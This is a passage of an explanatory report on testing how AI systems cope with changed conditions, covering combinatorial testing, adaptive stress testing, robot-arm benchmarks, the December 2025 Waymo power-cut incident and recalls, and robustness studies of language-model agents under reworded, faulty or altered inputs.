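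Some of these contradictions may be chance. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the robots that behave partly at random and found similar rates of both effects, but a robot that failed purely at random would also have stable rates. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another test of simulated robot arms, gives stronger evidence that combining changes does extra damage. Three combinations cut success to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although each change alone had left it between 69.6% and 99.2%. Two of those combinations contained only two changes. Each change alone broke at most 30.4% of tasks, so if neither made the other worse, two together would have left at least 39% of tasks working, even if they broke entirely different tasks.

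*ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested language models that call outside tools and found that they also generally succeeded less often under two kinds of perturbation combined than under the more damaging of the two alone.

Running every combination of the robot's six factors would take 15,625 runs per parcel. Mathematicians have a shortcut, called an orthogonal array, which covers every pair of settings in far fewer runs. Sloane, in *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays*, lists one for exactly this case: six factors, five levels and 25 runs. The construction needs only remainders. Number each factor's levels from 0 to 4, choose two numbers a and b in the same range, and set the six factors to

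a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. With a = 2 and b = 3, the settings are 2, 3, 0, 3, 1 and 4. The 25 choices of a and b give the 25 runs. Any two of the six settings are enough to work out a and b, so each pair of settings turns up in exactly one run.

These 25 runs, the same number as in the one-factor sweep, cover all 375 pairs of settings, such as dim lamps with a wet floor or a tilted camera with soft bags. But the results are harder to interpret, because nearly every run changes several things at once and you can't tell from a failure which of them mattered. The runs also cover only a fifth of all sets of three settings. Covering every set of three would take at least 125 runs, and every set of four at least 625.

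NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies of ordinary software from 1999 to 2004, which found that most failures involved one or two factors, progressively fewer involved three or more, and almost none involved more than six. In NIST's example of a two-factor failure, a fault appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. If no failure needs more than t factors, testing every combination of settings for each group of t factors is about as good as testing everything. NIST recommends a t of four to six.

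This rule may not carry over to learned systems. A fault in ordinary software often sits in a line of code that depends on a few conditions, but a neural network has no such lines, and every part of the input can affect the answer a little. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that the method assumes failures come from a small number of factors, and that its users have mostly aimed for coverage without modelling how the factors interact.

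Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations of four factors, the kind and strength of the image damage and the kind and strength of the text error. Because they knew where the failures were, they could check how well pairwise coverage works. For the Qwen models, 25 runs that covered every pair of settings found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the harshest combinations found 65–68%, and starting with the combinations that had most often broken other models on other photographs found about 80%. However, a tester who relies on past failures will be slow to find a weakness that no earlier model had.

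Testing only at the harshest settings also missed failures at milder ones. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11–14% failed at a milder setting. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" under slight blur and under a mild misspelling, but answered "Brown" when the two were combined. The same question passed every combination at full strength. One reason is that the program may garble different letters at different strengths, so a mild text error can damage a word that a stronger one leaves intact.

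### Searching for failures

A search program uses the results so far to decide what to test next. This saves runs when failures are rare, but the program needs a criterion for which failures are worth finding. Turning a picture black, for example, will make an image classifier fail, but that failure isn't worth finding. *TESTNAV* (2026) therefore looks for combinations of changes that do the most damage while keeping the input as faithful as possible to the original. It keeps a combination only if no other is both more damaging and more faithful.

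In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in world models, which predict the result of each possible action and which robots can use to plan. For a simulated pushing task with 12,016 valid starting conditions, they limited each search to 64 tests. Choosing at random found a failure above a fixed threshold in 10.9% of searches, a standard search method in 40.6%, and their own method in 54.7%. The advantage over random choice is clear, but the difference between the two search methods could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

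A search that keeps the worst results will tend to include some that were bad only by chance. Shi and colleagues therefore froze their list of failures and repeated the tests with new random seeds. In another experiment, they tried conditions one step away from the worst cases. The errors stayed high, averaging 1.252 near the worst cases and at most 0.608 near the comparison cases. The weak regions were therefore real, but Shi and colleagues note that this doesn't show how often a robot would enter one.

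Adaptive stress testing brings probability into the search itself. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, had a learning program control everything in a simulation that the system under test can't control, such as the wind or the movements of other aircraft. The program receives a score at each step and another at the end:

- during the run, the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance it chooses
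- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system has failed, or a penalty equal to how far it was from failing

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to failure scores highest. Suppose one crash requires three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, and another requires only one, with a probability of 0.0001. The first path has a probability of 0.001, so before the bonus it scores −6.9, while the second scores −9.2. The program will therefore favour the first path, even though it requires more disturbances. The penalty for near misses guides the program towards failure before it has found any.

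Lee and colleagues applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters and found a near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18. In several of these, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft.

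The researchers picked starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the program steered towards it, so the 18% figure isn't an accident rate. In almost six million ordinary simulated encounters, a different version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%. The search also can't show that the other 82 encounters were safe, because the program may have missed a path to failure. Mathematical verification can sometimes rule failures out, but large, complex systems are hard to verify, so engineers often have to simplify them first.

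The same method can compare an old system with a new one. Lee and colleagues ran two simulations side by side and rewarded the program for making the new system fail while the old one stayed safe. A developer could use this before releasing an update to look for things the update has made worse.

Adaptive stress testing also tends to find accidents that no driver could have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues reported this problem in tests of self-driving cars, and found that the search kept returning the same kinds of failure. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider variety. The result also depends on the probabilities in the simulator. If its designers think pedestrians almost never step out between parked cars, the program will rank such accidents as unlikely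 and search mostly for others.

Other methods search for the most damaging dataset within a given distance of the original, rather than a damaging sequence of events. Many use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to make the points of one dataset match those of the other.

Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, solve a simpler problem. They choose a new average for some feature and find the nearest dataset that has it. Suppose the ages of three people, 20, 30 and 40, must change so that their average rises from 30 to 35. If distance is the sum of the squared changes, making everyone five years older gives a distance of 75, while making one person fifteen years older gives 225. By this measure, the smallest change that reaches a new average is always to shift everyone equally. The tester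 repeats this for a series of targets and watches how the model's answers change.

In Monteiro and Loubes's experiments, brightening pictures of clothes changed almost 20% of a classifier's answers, while darkening them had little effect. Shifting the average age or education in a set of income data changed nearly 10% of the answers. They can't say how many of the new income predictions were wrong, because nobody knows what a person would earn with a different education. A model may be right to predict a higher income for someone with more schooling. The method also makes everyone older without changing their jobs or marital status, so the edited records may be unrealistic even though they stay close to the original data.

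### Do more realistic changes predict real losses?

Sharpening or darkening an X-ray is easy, but hospitals more often change the scanner, which alters the image in ways no single adjustment can reproduce. Stammel and colleagues, whose mammogram result showed how simple perturbations can miss a large drop in performance, built a model that generates "counterfactual images", which show how the same patient's image would have looked on a different scanner.

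The generator learns to separate an image into known attributes, such as the scanner, and a code for everything else, including the patient's anatomy. To make a counterfactual image, the researchers keep the code, replace the scanner label and generate the image again. The generator is a causal model because its designers must state in advance which attributes affect the image and whether those attributes affect each other. They assumed that the scanner and the patient's recorded sex each affect a chest X-ray but not each other.

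Stammel and colleagues then checked the method against real images. They trained classifiers on X-rays from one group, such as a single make of scanner, to detect pneumonia. They then measured how performance changed on three kinds of test: real images from the other group, counterfactual images of that group, and ordinary images with changes to properties such as contrast, brightness and sharpness. The table gives the correlation between the performance change on each artificial test and the change on real images from the other group.

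| What differed from training | Counterfactual images | Best simple perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Tests with the counterfactual images also correctly predicted the direction of change when performance improved. One scanner's images were easier for the classifiers than those they had trained on, and the simple perturbations didn't show this.

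These correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works. The scanner figure pools 18 results from only two changes of scanner, one that helped the classifiers and one that hurt them. A test that predicts those two directions correctly will have a high correlation even if it can't tell a good classifier from a slightly better one. The rank correlation for the counterfactual images was only 0.49, which is well above the 0.13 for the best simple perturbation but a weak basis for choosing between two similar products.

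Results on mammograms were weaker, with a correlation of 0.69. The counterfactual images correctly predicted the direction of the change in performance in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the fall, especially on one scanner. On another scanner, where the real loss was small, most of the simple perturbations gave closer estimates. The simple perturbations were at a disadvantage throughout because the researchers applied each at only one strength. They acknowledge that the right strength is hard to choose, because a weak change may have no measurable effect and a strong one may produce images that no hospital would see.

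The generator has to learn what each scanner's images look like, so it needs images from the new scanner, but not their diagnoses. A hospital could use the method with unlabelled images from its new machine, but before the machine arrives, it would need another hospital to share images from the same type of scanner.

### Large shifts can be harmless

Testers often label perturbations from mild to severe and assume that severe ones do more damage. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this assumption in *Severe but Harmless*, using two general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on road traffic. They measured how much traffic readings differed between weekdays and weekends, between peak and off-peak hours, and between sets of roadside sensors, then compared those differences with the change in the models' errors. In one of their three datasets, ranking the shifts by size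 gave almost the reverse of ranking them by their effect on error.

| Change in conditions | Wasserstein distance | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| One set of sensors to another | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Peak to off-peak hours | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The models' design explains much of this. Before making a forecast, each model subtracts the average of the recent readings and divides by their spread. Readings of 100, 120 and 140 cars therefore become the same input as readings of 1,100, 1,120 and 1,140. The forecast for the second set is 1,000 higher and the error is the same, although the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is 1,000. The distance mostly reflects differences in the level of traffic, which the model removes.

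The distance also ignores the order of the readings. If the morning rush moved from eight o'clock to eleven, the day would contain the same readings and the distance would be zero, but a forecaster could be badly wrong. A similar shift may explain the weekend result, since weekend traffic follows a different daily pattern. Nearly all the increase in Chronos-2's error came on Saturdays, when the error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays.

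Part of the mismatch comes from how Bishi and colleagues measured damage. Fewer cars pass in off-peak hours, so an error counted in cars tends to shrink even if the forecast is no better. As a proportion of traffic, Chronos-2's off-peak error in this dataset rose by 63%. The researchers also compared the models with a simple forecast based on historical averages, which allows for some hours being easier to predict than others. On that measure, there was no relation between distance and damage, and the weekend shift still did the most damage of all nine shifts despite having the smallest distance in its dataset. The simple forecast beat both models on those weekends, so a traffic authority that had chosen a model based on weekday results would have had better weekend forecasts from the historical averages.

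The study covers two models and only traffic data, and nine shifts are too few to establish a general pattern. Bishi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation above 0.60 between distance and error across separate datasets. Distance may therefore roughly predict error on entirely new data but fail to rank the changes within one deployment. It would be unwise to test the warehouse robot under only the dimmest lamps and assume that it is safe under anything brighter.

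### One kind of reliability at a time

A robot that passes a stress test on lighting may still be overconfident, or fail to notice that it is looking at something entirely new. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarised a Stanford study of whether these qualities go together. The researchers evaluated more than 500 models that recognised animal species, cancer in medical images or land use in satellite pictures. They measured five things:

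- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on data that differ somewhat
- the ability to recognise data that differ greatly
- how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- resistance to deliberate tampering

Almost every change to the training process improved only one of these. For example, adding edited copies of the training pictures helped the model handle somewhat different data but did not clearly improve its confidence estimates or its ability to recognise unfamiliar data. The exception was pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a broad task and then adapt it to the one they need. Pre-training improved all the reliability measures but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

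CSET published its summary before work began on technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Pre-training has since become routine, so many current systems already have this advantage. The individual measures still test different things. If a hospital plans to send a scan to a radiologist whenever the classifier's confidence is low, measuring the classifier's accuracy on a new scanner does little to show whether that plan will work. The hospital also has to check whether confidence is low on the scans the classifier gets wrong.

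## How well do robots and driverless cars cope when physical conditions change?

An image classifier used with a new scanner has to give the same answers even though the images look different. A robot also has to move, so a change in its surroundings can affect what it should do as well as what its sensors detect.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on simulated robot arms. It tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers train these models on recorded demonstrations and usually test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. The standard test keeps the camera and lighting fixed, and several models score above 97% on it.

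Fei and colleagues changed seven things: the camera, the arm's starting position, the layout of the objects, the instructions, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Some changes were slight, such as turning the camera by 2 degrees, and others were large, such as moving it back to twice its usual distance. They began with 14,000 variants and discarded many that all or most of their models could solve, which left 10,030. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on a random sample of the same changes.

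All ten models had lower success rates on the variants, by 24 to 61 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT, which did best, fell from 97.1% to 69.6%. π0 fell from 94.2% to 53.6%, and succeeded in only 6.0% of the variants with a new starting position.

Scores had risen by autumn 2026. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the model ABot-M0 on the standard tasks and ran it on the variants without further training. In *E0.5*, the X-Era AI Lab Team (2026) did the same with its own model. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller model, w²VLA. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

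| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 (2026) | E0.5 (2026) | w²VLA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard tasks) | 97.1 | 96.75 | 98.9 | 88.6 |
| Camera | 56.4 | 65.7 | 84.4 | 9.8 |
| Starting position | 31.9 | 60.8 | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 67.3 |
| Instructions | 79.5 | 83.9 | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Sensor noise | 75.8 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 87.0 |
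| Background | 93.3 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 87.5 |
| All variants | 69.6 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 69.7 |

E0.5 still fails about ten times as often on the variants as on the standard tasks (11.2% against 1.1%), roughly the same ratio as OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier. E0.5 also did much worse on LIBERO-PRO, a separate set of changes to the same tasks, succeeding 55.4% of the time overall and 23% of the time when the objects' positions changed.

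### Why geometric changes do more damage

Under a redder lamp, the soup tin stays in the same place in the picture and the arm should make the same movement, so the model only has to ignore the colour. Turning the camera shifts the tin in the picture even though the tin hasn't moved. With the camera a metre away, a turn of θ degrees shifts things near the centre of the picture by the equivalent of about 100 × tan θ centimetres. That is 3.5 cm for 2 degrees, the angle by which the forklift turned the warehouse robot's camera, and 17.6 cm for 10 degrees. A model that has learned to reach for whatever appears at a certain spot in the picture will miss by that much.

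A new starting position may require movements that the demonstrations didn't include. For example, an arm that starts 10 cm further to the right has to move 10 cm further to the left. Fei and colleagues found signs that the models were partly repeating memorised movements. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target object had moved.

A camera on the robot arm's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper and shows where the object is relative to it. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, it succeeded 10.4% of the time under camera changes, compared with 56.4% for the version with one.

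The X-Era team addressed geometry more directly in E0.5. They built it on a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from pictures, and trained it to predict the scene's geometry after the arm has moved. In a separate test on randomised scenes, a smaller version succeeded 16.4% of the time with no geometric training and 29.4% when it learned to predict the future scene. Learning to reconstruct the current scene hardly helped, with a success rate of 16.6%. Training on broad data may also help. π0.5, a successor to π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data and does fairly well under camera changes. However, three papers report different scores for it under those changes (72.0%, 75.4% and 78.4%), so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

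The ranking of the seven factors also depends on how much the testers changed each one, and it differs from model to model. w²VLA lost less than 2 points under changes of lighting, background or noise, but nearly 79 points under camera changes. It marks the target's location in the picture and passes that location to the part that controls the arm. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the control part learned which arm movement goes with each spot in the picture, which only holds for the original camera position. The small losses elsewhere are less impressive than they look, because the researchers gave the model object locations taken directly from the simulator, and changes in lighting don't affect those locations.

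w²VLA's overall score is nevertheless almost identical to OpenVLA-OFT's. A model described in *ΔWAM* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University and four partner institutions, has yet another profile, with 96.2% for new starting positions but only 58.4% for new layouts. Its published total of 87.8% is also doubtful, since its seven factor scores, weighted by the number of variants, give about 82.8%.

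High scores on reworded instructions can also mislead because a model may be largely ignoring the instructions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well when Fei and colleagues removed the instructions. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the models usually still picked up the original one. Tsagkas and colleagues saw something similar on a real robot arm. They trained π0.5 to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm. When they told it to rotate the banana, it tended to move the banana back.

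### Training on varied conditions

If developers know which conditions will change, they can vary those conditions during training. Engineers call this domain randomisation. Before each practice run, a simulator draws new values for such things as camera angle, lamp colour, floor friction or the weight of a parcel. Training then looks for the model m with the highest average score over the whole range:

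maximise E[S(m, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where ξ is one set of conditions, p(ξ) is how often the simulator draws it, and S is the model's score under it.

Floor friction shows why training a robot under varied conditions can work. A robot moving at speed v on a floor with friction μ needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is 9.8 m/s². At 1 m/s, that is 8.5 cm on a dry floor with friction 0.6 and 25.5 cm on a wet one with friction 0.2. A robot trained only on the dry floor can learn to brake 9 cm before the packing bench, and will then hit the bench when rain makes the floor wet. A robot trained across the whole range of friction will do badly if it always brakes at 9 cm. It could learn to always brake 26 cm early, which wastes time on dry days, or to judge from a slight skid how slippery the floor is. But if the camera never moved during training, learning to cope with a moved camera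 would not have improved the robot's average score.

Fei and colleagues tested this idea on robot arms. They replayed the recorded movements from the original demonstrations in altered scenes, kept the runs that still succeeded, and used more than 20,000 of them to retrain a version of OpenVLA-OFT. The new scenes varied the camera, lighting, background, noise and instructions, and added objects. The arm's starting position and the locations of the target objects stayed the same.

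| What changed in the test | Before retraining | After retraining | Varied in the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Only by adding objects |
| Starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |

The retrained model still failed in about 70% of the variants with a new starting position. The 8.6-point gain on those variants may not come from the variety of scenes, because the researchers didn't report a comparison model given the same amount of extra training on the standard scenes. The camera result is impressive, but the camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle angles well outside the training range.

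The replay method also suggests why some factors are harder to randomise. A recorded movement still picks up the tin when the lamp or the camera changes, so developers can replay it to get a new demonstration with little extra work. If the tin has moved or the arm starts somewhere else, the old movement will miss, and someone has to record a new demonstration or have a program generate one. Fei and colleagues left out moved objects because the generated movements weren't reliable enough.

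RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, has both clean and randomised scenes. Ma and colleagues trained six versions of ABot-M0 on a mixture of the two, and each version's success rates in the two kinds of scene were within 0.8 points of each other. When the X-Era team compared models trained only on clean scenes, ABot-M0's success rate fell from 57.4% in clean scenes to 30.4% in randomised ones, and FastWAM's fell from 77.8% to 1.9%. The two teams' training also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how much the randomised scenes helped.

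Models that do well in randomised scenes can still do badly under other changes. *ΔWAM* includes results for three models that succeeded about 92% of the time in RoboTwin's randomised scenes, but between 19% and 30% of the time on a related test that moved the camera.

### From the simulator to real robots

The seven factors in LIBERO-Plus don't include friction, object weight or wear in the arm's motors, so a high score is no evidence that a robot can handle the wet floor by the loading door. Some of LIBERO's simulated objects also don't look like what they are supposed to be, so Tsagkas and colleagues had to supply object locations. The image-recognition part of their model couldn't find the cream cheese, for instance, because it is a plain blue box.

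Several groups tested their models on real robots in 2026, though with few trials. The X-Era team tested the model E0.5 on a humanoid and a two-armed robot. The tasks were placing a computer mouse, packing a charger and clearing rubbish. The harder version had unfamiliar chargers, new mouse positions and more rubbish, including items absent from training. E0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 73.3% on the humanoid and from 86.7% to 66.7% on the other robot. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the true rate behind the 73.3% could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. In the harder version on the two-armed robot, E0.5 succeeded in one more trial than π0.5.

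The real-robot tests in *ΔWAM* suggest that changes in appearance can do more harm than simulations show. In simulation, the π0.5 model scored 96.9% under changed lighting and 94.6% with changed backgrounds. When it moved cooking ingredients with a real arm, its average progress score was 0.73 out of 1 under normal conditions, but only 0.10 under green light and the same with a new tabletop background. The ΔWAM model held up well on that task, but its score for wiping a whiteboard fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the background changed. These scores are rough because each condition had only three trials, and green light may be a harsher change than most of the simulated ones. Still, a factory would be taking a risk if it skipped lighting tests because of the simulated scores.

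When Tsagkas and colleagues cluttered the table in front of their real robot arm with three to five extra objects, its score on familiar tasks also fell, by 16.6%. The arm still reached for the right object but sometimes closed its gripper in mid-air.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*.

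The cars had dealt with dark traffic lights before. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat one as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it had not dealt with so many at once, in gridlocked traffic, with police directing vehicles at some junctions. The cars sent requests faster than the staff could answer them, and some blocked the road while they waited.

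A queue of cars waiting for remote help can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need a minute per request. Together they can answer 600 requests an hour, which is more than enough for 800 cars that each ask once every two hours. But if 400 of those cars ask within a few minutes, the last one waits more than half an hour.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

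City records link Waymo cars to three problems for the fire department. One car was in the way at the burning substation, another blocked a unit on its way to a second fire, and a third stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. because the suspension didn't clear the cars that were already stuck.

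So many cars stopped because they all ran the same software, met the same condition within a few hours and depended on the same remote staff, so one car's delay made delays for the others more likely. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

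Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That fits the evidence. A single car would probably have passed a test at one dark junction, since Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver and the company says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts. To find the problem, testers would have had to vary how many cars needed help at the same time. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers handling an emergency called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

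After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems. According to SFCTA, it declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car or when it would increase its capacity. Outsiders therefore can't work out how large a power cut the new arrangements could handle. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies rehearse those plans with local agencies, on the road if necessary.

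### Road closures and recalls in 2026

Waymo later had problems with a much more ordinary change in conditions. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) mentions several cases of cars driving into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix.

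Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said there were no injuries or crashes at the construction site. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, and this was the second time that year it had halted freeway rides in California.

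At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives two reasons: cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Roadworks belong on any list of test conditions for a driverless car, unlike a power cut across a third of a city, which few testers would think of. Waymo had known about the problem with roadworks since at least June. Its first fix may have worked only for the kinds of closure the cars had already met, which is a reason to test a repair on new layouts of cones, signs and barriers as well as those that caused the recall.

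## How well do language models and AI agents cope when wording, tools or information change?

For software that works with text, an unfamiliar condition might be an odd turn of phrase or a date in a new format. Such changes matter most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, and acting on the results. Suppose the warehouse uses an agent to deal with lost parcels. A customer writes "kettle never came, want my money back" instead of filling in the refund form, the stock database starts writing dates with the day before the month, and someone leaves last year's refund rules in the shared folder. The agent has to handle all three, and if it gets one wrong, it may pay out money that is hard to recover.

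### Rephrased instructions, faulty tools and new formats

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer and passes only if the booking database ends up exactly as it should. In GAIA, it answers questions that require web searches, files or code. The researchers used 165 GAIA tasks but only 26 from τ-bench, because an earlier check had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks.

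Each agent did every task five times with nothing changed. The researchers then tested three changes separately. To vary the wording, they had another model rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, so a question about France's capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" To simulate faults, a program made 20% of tool calls go wrong, mostly with timeouts, server errors and refusals to take more requests. To vary the formats, the program renamed fields and reformatted data, so "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

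Most models scored nearly as well with the faults and new formats as without them. Rewording the instructions barely affected some models' scores but lowered others considerably. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a server error looks like a bigger problem than a typing error.

However, the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before returning an error to the agent. An error reaches the agent in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would finish about four in five tasks without receiving an error. The researchers also acknowledge that their format changes leave out larger ones, such as a company moving to a new version of a tool.

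Rewording did little harm to most of the leading models on the airline tasks, but it hurt several of them badly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a clumsily worded airline request still leads to one of a few possible bookings, while on the open web a slightly different reading of a request can start a different search, which affects every later step.

The agents were inconsistent even when nothing changed between runs. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36, and one that succeeds three times gets 0.04. Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to tackle a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds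 of action each time but in a different order. Since an agent that fails a reworded task once might also have failed the original, a single failure is weak evidence that the rewording caused it.

### Missing, redundant and wrong information

A typing error leaves the agent with all the information it needs. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, changed the information itself. They altered four things an agent relies on, each in three ways. In the warehouse, the twelve combinations might look like this:

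| What changes | Something is missing | Something is redundant | Something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | No order number | A long story about an earlier order | A misspelt product name |
| The written procedures | No mention of the approval step | Last year's rules beside the current ones | "Refund, then check the return" |
| The earlier conversation | The summary omits the agreed amount | The summary includes another customer's complaint | The summary links the complaint to the wrong parcel |
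| The tool descriptions | A required field isn't listed | The same tool appears under three names | A false limit on what the tool can do |

The study tested ten models on two sets of tasks: APEX-Agents, which imitates work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon, which involves everyday software. A separate language model checked that every altered task kept its goal and could still be solved. If a change removed something essential, the agent could ask for it and a simulated user would answer.

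The table gives each model's score on the unaltered tasks and its relative loss. The capability index is a general score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents: score | Relative loss | Toolathlon: score | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
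| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |
| Average | | 70.3 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 26.4% |

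Every model's score fell on both sets, but the individual figures are rough because each set has only 25 tasks and each model attempted each version of a task once. GLM-5.2 scored 16.0 on Toolathlon, which is four tasks solved, so one lucky or unlucky run would change its relative loss a great deal. The Toolathlon tasks also aren't a random sample of the full set of 79. Xu and colleagues kept the 25 for which they could finish all the runs within their computing budget.

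The most harmful change differed between the two sets. On Toolathlon, leaving something out of the user's request did far more damage than any other combination. On APEX-Agents, several changes to procedures and several kinds of redundant material did similar damage, and wrong procedures did slightly more than the rest.

One of the failures shows how a small omission can ruin an answer. An agent had to work out how much value a company would gain by buying another. The formula is

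(X − Y) · Z

where X is the multiple of earnings at which the market values the buyer, Y is the multiple it pays for the target, and Z is the target's earnings. With X = 17.1, Y = 4.5 and Z = 466 million dollars, the answer is 5,871.6 million. Xu and colleagues deleted X from the notes of an earlier conversation, although it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for Z, calculated 4.5 × 466 and reported 2,097.0 million, which is the price of the target. It never asked for the missing number.

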